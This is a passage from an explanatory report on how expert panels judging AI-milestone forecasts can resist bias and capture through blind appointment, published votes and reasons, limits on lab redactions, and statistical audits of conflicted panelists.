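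The flaw had existed for three weeks, since reviewers began discussing papers and revising their scores. ICLR couldn't tell which changes had come from pressure, so it restored every score to its value before the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair. In a later retrospective, ICLR reported that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to that in earlier years. The repair seems to have worked, but it also erased changes that reviewers had made honestly.

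ACL Rolling Review used the same website but had much less trouble. Its reviewers had already finalised nearly all their reviews, so there was little left to influence, according to *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025). HotCRP, a different review site, had a breach in January 2026. Its *Security notice 202601* (2026) says the attacker downloaded the files of about 500 papers but couldn't see who had written or reviewed them.

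A forecast panel can copy both forms of protection by locking votes early and keeping names apart from texts. ICLR needed an online database to manage about 18,000 reviewers, but a clerk serving nine panelists can keep the list of codes on paper in a locked drawer. Disclosure forms will usually make the panelists' own names public, so the other main thing the clerk must keep secret is the early votes, which would be worth money to anyone trading on the verdict.

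### Hiding who appointed the judge

Panelists may also lean towards whoever chose them. In international arbitration, each side commonly appoints one of three arbitrators. A side can pick someone who already agrees with it, which researchers call a selection effect. An arbitrator may also start to favour a side because it appointed them, which is an affiliation effect. Researchers can't easily separate the two effects using past cases, because arbitrators aren't appointed at random.

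Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, tested whether arbitrators favor the side that appoints them. They gave arbitration professionals a short invented dispute and asked how the two sides should share its costs. At random, they told some participants that one side had appointed them and gave others a blind appointment, which hid who had chosen them. In *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, published by Wolters Kluwer, Puig reported that among 266 participants, being appointed by one side made people about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

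The effect is surprisingly large given that the participants had no real client and nothing to gain. However, arbitrators have more freedom in dividing costs than in most decisions, and the experiment didn't test how three arbitrators would decide together.

An experiment with forensic experts found a similar effect in more realistic conditions. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The difference was larger on a checklist that required judgments about personality than on one based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

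The forensic experts were paid and believed the work was real, whereas the arbitrators knew they were answering a survey. But the arbitrators' task was closer to a panelist's, since they were deciding between two sides rather than advising one. Both experiments assigned people at random, so a side's choice of sympathetic experts can't explain either result.

A 20-point lean could have a large effect on a panel if one party appoints every member. If nine panelists are each 50% likely to vote yes, the chance of a yes verdict is also 50%. If the claiming lab appoints the whole panel, as OpenAI did with its Olympiad graders, and each member becomes 70% likely to vote yes, the chance of a yes verdict rises to 90%. If the lab appoints only three of the nine, the chance is 66%, and it returns to 50% if a rival appoints another three who lean equally far the other way. Applying a result about legal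 costs to AI milestones is a stretch, but the calculation shows why one interested party should never appoint a whole panel.

Records of real arbitrations are harder to interpret. One analysis found that dissents by party-appointed arbitrators nearly always favoured the party that had appointed them. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, objects that the analysis counted every separate opinion as a dissent, even when the arbitrator agreed with the result. Such opinions also appeared in only 22% of the cases, and the arbitrators were unanimous in the rest.

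To appoint a forecast panel blind, the claiming lab, its main rival and the organiser could each nominate ten experts and strike up to five names from each of the other two lists. The clerk then draws three panelists at random from what remains of each list and tells nobody who nominated whom. The nominators have to promise not to contact the experts, and the clerk removes any panelist who learns from a nominator who chose them. If the strikes empty a list, its nominator has to propose more names.

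That last possibility is plausible, because two opponents with five strikes each can remove all ten names on a list. Limiting each opponent to three strikes would always leave at least four names, and is probably the better rule.

Blind appointment can remove most of the affiliation effect but not the selection effect. If a lab could fill the panel with nine enthusiasts who each had an 80% chance of voting yes, it would get a yes verdict 98% of the time, even if none of them knew who had chosen them. The procedure therefore also needs the strikes and the lottery. People with well-known opinions can also often guess who nominated them. A reader's comment under the Wolters Kluwer article makes this point about arbitrators, who may work it out once they hear each side's case. The clerk can ask panelists to guess their nominator and compare the answers with chance, as with guesses about who made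 each forecast.

*Blind Appointments in Arbitration* (2016) argues that the method keeps the benefits of letting the parties help choose the panel. Rogers reports that parties generally avoid it, and that 79% of respondents to a 2017 survey said appointing an arbitrator gave a party more confidence in the process. A forecasting organiser can adopt the method without having to persuade two paying clients.

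Rogers also defends arbitrators who openly take their appointer's side seriously, because they can stop a panel from agreeing too quickly. A forecast panel can get much of that benefit without partisans by giving one panelist the job of arguing against whatever the others seem to agree on. The job should rotate between questions, and the clerk should assign it only after the sealed votes are in, so it can't affect anyone's first judgment.

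## Publishing reasons and votes, and testing them for bias

Secrecy protects a panel until it has voted. Afterwards, forecasters who lost points will want to know how the panel reached its verdict and whether any judge's job, shares or old predictions determined it. They can't learn either from the result and vote count alone, such as "No, six votes to three".

### What a verdict should contain

The published verdict should begin with the question as the panel understood it, because terms like "best researchers" have several reasonable meanings. It should then give the evidence, the majority's reasons and the dissenters' reasons. The organiser should add how each panelist voted, what ties the voting panelists had, and who stepped aside and why.

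For the panel of nine, the verdict might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | No, by six votes to three, on January 31, 2031 |
| Question as read | By December 31, 2030, could any AI system do the work of a leading lab's best researchers? "The work" includes choosing a project and finishing it. "Best" means the top tenth of a lab's research staff. The panel agreed on this reading on January 9, before it saw any evidence. |
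| Evidence | Thirty unlabelled reports on ten research problems; the claiming lab's logs of eight projects that its system ran for three months or more; a statement from the lab and a critic's reply |
| Majority's reasons | The system's reports scored at least as well as the human researchers' on seven of the ten problems. But in five of the eight long projects, the lab's staff had to drop the system's plan and choose another. |
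| Dissent | Good researchers also change plans when colleagues object. The question asks what a system could do, and this one finished three long projects without help. |
| Votes | Each panelist's name, vote and signed reasons. The sealed first vote was five to four for no, and one panelist switched from yes to no after the discussion. |
| Ties of those who voted | One panelist left the claiming lab in August 2029 and sold $240,000 of its shares before seeing the evidence. This panelist voted yes. The other eight have no ties beyond index funds. |
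| Recusals | The employees of the claiming lab and its rival withdrew. The committee on challenges removed the two panelists who had published forecasts. Alternates took all four seats. |
| Verdict without the tied panelist | No, by six votes to two |
| Evidence the public can't see | The project logs. Without them, two of the majority would have voted yes, and the verdict would have been yes by five votes to four. |

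The panel agreed on how to read the question before it saw the evidence, so that nobody could pick whichever meaning of "best" gave the answer they wanted.

The last row is the most troubling because its answer depends on records that only the panel has read. Those records counted against the lab that supplied them, so readers have little reason to think the lab made them up. If secret records had changed the answer from no to yes, the organiser should have sent an independent expert to the lab to check them.

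### What organisers publish now

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, whose organisers gave the Othello example, launched in a test version in 2019. The organisers planned to start with at least five members, publish their names and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Members would publicly pledge to answer as well as they could, but they would not have to justify their votes. The organisers expected each batch of questions to take a member about three hours, plus some overhead, which would have left little time to write reasons.

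The AI Forecasting Resolution Council's request form required whoever asked for a verdict to supply the exact wording that members would see, and forecasters were supposed to see the same wording. Any panel should copy this rule. The form also let people request private verdicts, which would not appear in the public database. No public record of a Council verdict seems to survive, so it is hard to say how well the plan would have worked.

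Metaculus's competition rules of June 2025 give it sole discretion over each question's final resolution. The rules bar its employees, the employees of a competition's sponsors, and their close relatives and housemates from competing, so people who resolve questions can't win prizes through their own decisions. But the rules don't require Metaculus to give reasons for a resolution, and they don't cover a resolver who owns shares in the lab a question is about. These gaps hardly matter when anyone can look up the answer, but they would matter a great deal for a question that needs a panel.

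Metaculus can also correct a resolution later, but it normally doesn't change the prizes once it has announced the winners. An organiser who publishes a panel's reasons should therefore wait, perhaps 30 days, before paying out, so that readers have time to point out factual errors. Readers shouldn't be able to contest the panel's judgment itself, because every forecaster who lost would have a reason to.

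### When having to explain a decision improves it

Panelists who know they must give reasons may judge more carefully. Whether they do depends on when they learn of this requirement and who they think will read the reasons.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay confidential, while others expected to defend their views to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half wrote down their thoughts before choosing a position and half afterwards. Scorers rated the thoughts from 1 to 7, giving higher marks for recognising several sides of an issue and connecting them.

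| Whom the participant expected to face | Wrote thoughts before taking a position | Wrote thoughts after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face someone with unknown views made people think in more complex ways, but only if they hadn't yet taken a position. Those who had already taken one thought in simpler terms when they had to defend it. People who knew their listener's politics often shifted towards the listener's views. Among those who wrote their thoughts first, the average position on a seven-point scale, where higher means more liberal, was 4.80 for people who expected to face nobody, 5.49 for those who expected a liberal and 4.37 for those who expected a conservative.

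These effects are modest, since even 2.05 is near the bottom of the scale, and seeing more sides of an issue doesn't guarantee a correct answer. But *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a large review, reached much the same conclusion. People were most likely to think self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, cared about how people reached their decisions and had a legitimate reason to ask.

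Under other conditions, accountability can do nothing or make judgment worse. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability don't help. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists ways it backfires, such as by making people cling to failing decisions or pay more attention to details that prove little.

An organiser can create most of the helpful conditions with little effort. It should tell panelists when it appoints them that it will publish their reasons, and have them write those reasons before they fill in yes or no. It should also keep its own and its funders' opinions to itself. Panelists will always have some idea of what their audience thinks, because they can guess, for example, that the users of a particular forecasting site expect rapid progress. But the readers of a verdict always include people who gained from it and people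 who lost, so no answer will please them all.

The results also strengthen the case for recusing panelists who have published confident forecasts. These panelists took a position years before the panel met, so asking them for reasons may only lead them to defend it better.

These benefits may be smaller outside the laboratory. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that in most experiments, people didn't know what their evaluators would count as a good way of deciding, so they had to think of something they could defend to anyone. Employees usually know what their organisation approves of and can simply imitate it. A long form with a box for each approved step would probably encourage such imitation. An organiser might do better to ask two open questions: which piece of evidence mattered most, and what would have changed the vote?

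In another experiment, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*) randomly divided forecasters in a ten-month geopolitical tournament into three groups. The first was held accountable only for accuracy. The second was held accountable for process, or how they thought, which the researchers scored partly from activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts, and partly from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. The third was held accountable for both accuracy and process.

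| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

These scores use the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, so they are about twice as large as they would be on the 0-to-1 version. Forecasters who weren't held accountable for anything did much worse, at 0.41, but the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Holding forecasters accountable for their process had a different benefit. Their explanations did more to improve other forecasters' accuracy.

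The organiser can't score a panel the way the most accurate group was scored, because no answer key exists for the panel's verdict. It can hold panelists accountable only for their process, which did less for accuracy but produced more useful explanations. The organiser can partly make up for this by mixing in old cases whose answers later became clear. For example, it could give panelists the evidence available in early 2025 on whether a benchmark result was genuine, and score them against what researchers discovered a year later. Some panelists will remember the answer, so obscure cases work best.

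### Named or anonymous votes

Publishing each panelist's vote lets readers check whether panelists vote in line with their interests. But it also shows the votes to the panelists' employers, funders and friends, and to people who have bet on the outcome.

A French figure skating judge at the 2002 Winter Olympics said her national federation had pushed her to support the Russian pair in return for a Russian judge's backing of French ice dancers. She later took this back. After the scandal, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which score, arguing that judges could then break such deals without anyone finding out.

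Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, tested whether this worked by comparing skaters' scores with and without a judge from their own country on the panel. The advantage of having a compatriot was about 20% larger after the change, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't show that anonymity made favouritism worse, but it found no improvement either, even though the average panel had grown from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted any one judge's bias.

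Zitzewitz recommended that skating resume publishing each judge's scores, in a database that outside researchers could search, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*. A forecast panel has an even stronger reason to publish each judge's votes. Skating has thousands of performances, so Zitzewitz could still measure the total effect of having a judge from the skater's country without knowing who gave which score. With only a few dozen questions for a panel to judge, anonymous votes would make that kind of study almost impossible.

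The US Federal Reserve provides evidence on publishing the discussion as well. Its interest-rate committee recorded its meetings for years, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In 1993 they learned that transcripts of all the tapes existed, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for future meetings. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare what members said before and after this change.

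Meetings became more scripted, and members interacted less. Newer members, who presumably had more to gain from impressing outsiders, changed the most. In the part of the meeting about the state of the economy, which they could prepare for, they used more numbers and covered more topics. In the less scripted debate about interest rates, they interrupted less and voiced less disagreement. So publication seems to have made them better prepared but more conformist. Hansen and colleagues think the preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity, because other members began to follow the newer members' choice of topics more closely. This measures influence, though, and doesn't show that the Fed set better interest rates.

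Formal dissent by the Fed's governors also became rarer around that time. According to figures in Calomiris (2020), they dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four times after 1993. The presidents of the Fed's regional banks dissented 72 times from 1994 to 2013. The figures don't show that the transcripts silenced the governors, since other things changed too, and the presidents kept dissenting under the same rule. Calomiris attributes the decline to members settling embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. An organiser who sees a long run of unanimous verdicts should suspect that the judges are doing the same.

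The committee's votes were public before 1993, so these results mostly concern the discussion. They suggest that a forecast panel should publish what each panelist writes and keep its discussions private. Panelists can then prepare their published writing carefully and still try out half-formed ideas on one another.

Named votes make bribery easier. Suppose someone holding contracts that pay out on a yes offers a panelist $50,000. If votes are public, the bettor can pay for the vote itself, so the panelist gets $50,000 for voting yes whatever the others do. If votes are secret, the bettor can safely pay only when the verdict is yes. When each of the other eight panelists is equally likely to vote yes or no, voting yes rather than no raises the chance of a yes verdict by 27 percentage points, so the panelist's expected gain from voting yes is about $13,700. The bettor would have to promise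 about $183,000 to make the bribe equally tempting. However, the panelist could still prove a secret vote by photographing the ballot.

Employers can also punish a vote more easily if they can see it. This is the best argument for anonymity, but recusal already removes much of the problem by taking the claiming lab's employees off the panel. The remaining panelists are mainly academics and others who may want a grant or a job from a lab one day, and some will still hesitate to offend it. Honest panelists may also avoid dissent if people assume that every dissenter has a motive, as members of the credit default swap committees do.

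Votes are hard to keep anonymous on a small panel. A unanimous verdict reveals every vote. If the organiser lists votes by type of tie to the lab and only one panelist used to work there, readers will know how that person voted.

Named votes seem better for most questions. The organiser should release them all at once, after they are final, so that nobody can lobby the panelists who haven't voted yet. If panelists face real threats, the organiser can give the names to an outside auditor immediately and publish them a few years later.

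### When a lab can cut the reasons

A panel that needs a lab's internal records will probably have to let the lab ask for cuts to the published reasons. In late 2026, two labs announced terms for similar work, in which outsiders assess the risks of the labs' models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, will get nearly the same access as Anthropic's employees and publish their results. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have moved into Anthropic's offices, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic says some of its information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. OpenAI announced similar arrangements with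 four groups in November. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of what such terms allow. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

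Publishing reasons and votes can still leave readers unable to judge who is right. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A forecast question on whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research would have been very close, but someone who had read only the public report would have thought the answer was clearly no.

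For its review of an earlier report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the group tried to mark every place where its conclusions drew on evidence that wasn't public. A forecast panel should do this too, and should agree on the other terms with the lab before it sees any evidence:

- The lab may ask the panel to remove specific facts, but never a vote, a conclusion or a criticism.
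- The panel marks each cut and describes the kind of information that is missing.
- Each panelist states whether they would have voted differently without the secret evidence.
- The lab has a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to ask for cuts.
- The lab checks only the description of the evidence. It doesn't see the votes or reasons until everyone else does.

The last term matters because a lab that learns the verdict early could prepare its publicity, and its staff could trade on the news. If the reasons contain secret facts, a lawyer without ties to the lab can compare them with the list of agreed cuts. The panel should give the auditor a full copy of the reasons on the day of the vote, so nobody can quietly soften them during a delay.

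### How to audit the votes

A panelist can publish sensible reasons for a vote even if they would have found equally sensible reasons for the opposite answer. A pattern across many votes is stronger evidence of bias. The simplest audit compares the votes of panelists who have ties to an interested party with the votes of those who don't, using the same questions so that both groups have seen the same evidence.

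The auditor should first work out which answer each conflicted panelist's interest favours, then compare how often conflicted panelists and their unconflicted colleagues vote for that answer. Counting yes votes isn't enough, because opposing interests can cancel out in the average.

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of votes needed in each group:

votes per group = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

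Here *p* is the average share of votes for the answer in question, and *d* is the gap the auditor wants to detect. With that many votes, the auditor has about an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. In that case, the auditor needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.04 = 100 votes from each group to detect a gap of 20 percentage points. If each question has three tied panelists, that takes 34 questions.

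| Gap between tied and untied panelists | Votes needed in each group | Questions, with three tied panelists on each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 45 | 15 |
| 20 points | 100 | 34 |
| 10 points | 400 | 134 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 534 |

A panel of nine that has three members with ties has six without, who supply twice as many votes as the rule assumes. If all the votes are independent, about 25 questions would then be enough to detect a 20-point gap. Most organisers will still send a panel fewer questions than that over several years, but they could pool their results if they all published votes and ties in the same format. The study of FDA committees could compare several kinds of tie because it had more than 15,000 votes.

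The auditor could also detect bias with fewer questions if each panelist gave a probability that the system reached the milestone, as well as a yes or no. If these probabilities typically vary by about 25 percentage points, the auditor needs 16 × 25² / 20² = 25 answers per group, or about nine questions, to detect a 20-point gap.

A single verdict can't show bias in this way. Suppose all three panelists with ties vote yes and the other six vote no. If the three yes votes were distributed at random among the nine panelists, this split would occur one time in 84. But those three may have voted yes because they understood the system better, and the auditor can't rule that out from one question.

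Even 34 questions don't fully solve this problem if the same three judges with ties to AI labs vote on all of them. Two of them might be unusually optimistic about AI whether or not they owned shares. The comparison is much more convincing if many different judges have ties, or if the same judge votes one way on questions about their own lab and another way on similar questions about other labs.

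The auditor can also recount each verdict without the tied panelists. Suppose the three tied panelists each have a 60% chance of voting yes and the six untied ones a 40% chance. Over 34 questions, the full panel would on average overturn the untied majority about 2.6 times and settle a three–three split among the untied panelists about nine times. Even without bias, if all nine had the same 40% chance, the full panel would still overturn the untied majority about 1.7 times. The direction of the reversals is more informative than their number. With the 20-point gap, nearly all of them turn a no into a yes, while without it slightly more turn a yes into a no.

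A recount that leaves out panelists with conflicts of interest shows which verdicts depended on their votes, so it is worth publishing even after the first question. It doesn't show how the others would have voted if those panelists had never been in the room, because they may have persuaded some of them.

Figure skating shows how large that second effect can be. Before judges became anonymous, a judge from the skater's own country gave the skater a higher score, and the other judges raised their scores too, possibly because the judges had traded votes. The compatriot's increase was about three times as large as each of the other judges' increases. If the compatriot adds three points and each of the other eight judges adds one, the skater's average rises by (3 + 8 × 1) / 9, or 1.22 points. An auditor who only compared judges on the same performance would see a two-point gap and conclude that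 the average had risen by 2/9, or 0.22 points, missing more than four-fifths of the advantage.

A forecast panel can catch some of this because the clerk keeps the sealed first votes. If untied panelists regularly move towards a tied colleague after the discussion, the auditor should look at what that colleague said. The colleague might know more and have persuaded them legitimately. To distinguish legitimate persuasion from bias, the organiser could draw lots to decide which questions each tied panelist joins, and check whether the untied panelists vote differently when that panelist is present. This test needs many more questions because the questions themselves differ.

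An organiser can test for bias towards a particular lab much sooner by adapting the name-swapping test used on AI judges. New readers judge old cases, and each sees only one randomly chosen copy of a file, because people who saw both would remember the first. One copy has the true names, and the other swaps the names of the claiming lab and its rival. If clearly more readers vote yes on the copy with the true names, the lab's name has probably influenced them.

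With 20 old cases and five readers for each copy, the organiser gets 100 votes for each version, again enough to detect a gap of about 20 points. At two hours per reading, the whole test takes 400 hours of expert time. The organiser should warn readers that some names may be false, and choose cases they are unlikely to recognise. The warning may make them more careful than a real panel, so a small gap wouldn't prove that the panel was fair. A large gap would be strong evidence that experts like these judge the same work differently depending on which lab they think produced it.
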